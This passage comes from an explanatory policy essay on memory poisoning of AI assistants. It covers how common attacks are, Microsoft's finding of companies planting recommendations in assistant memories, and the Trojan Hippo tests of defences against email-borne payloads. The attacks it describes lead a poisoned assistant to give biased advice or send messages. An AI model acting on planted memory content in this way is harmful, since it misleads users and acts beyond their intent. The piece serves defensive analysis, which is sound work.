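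Most public examples come from researchers. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS entry from April 2026, lists the technique as "Demonstrated", meaning shown in research or controlled environments. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that organisations have time to prepare.

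This objection has some force, because the expected harm depends on how many payloads users encounter. A company might reasonably accept a higher rate of biased advice while attacks are rare, or release the feature to a small group of users first. But there have probably been more attacks than are known, because victims may notice nothing unusual and some products kept no record of memory changes until recently. By February 2026, Microsoft had also found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

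How rarely the problem occurs today is also a poor guide to how often it will occur in a product that keeps its memories for years. Kasabji concludes that testing an assistant in a single session shows very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

### No perfect defence

The proposed rule requires that tested attacks succeed less often than a stated limit and that useful tasks still work. It does not require proof that no attack could work, because no assistant with memory would meet that standard.

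Some products may be unable to meet both conditions. In the *Trojan Hippo* tests, tracking untrusted information stopped every attack but also stopped the assistant from sending a reply after reading the inbox. A company in that position could release memory without automatic sending, require the user to confirm each recipient and message, or leave memory off in sessions that read email. Confirmation would need its own test, since people sometimes approve requests without reading them. OpenAI chose the simplest option in 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent with memory disabled.
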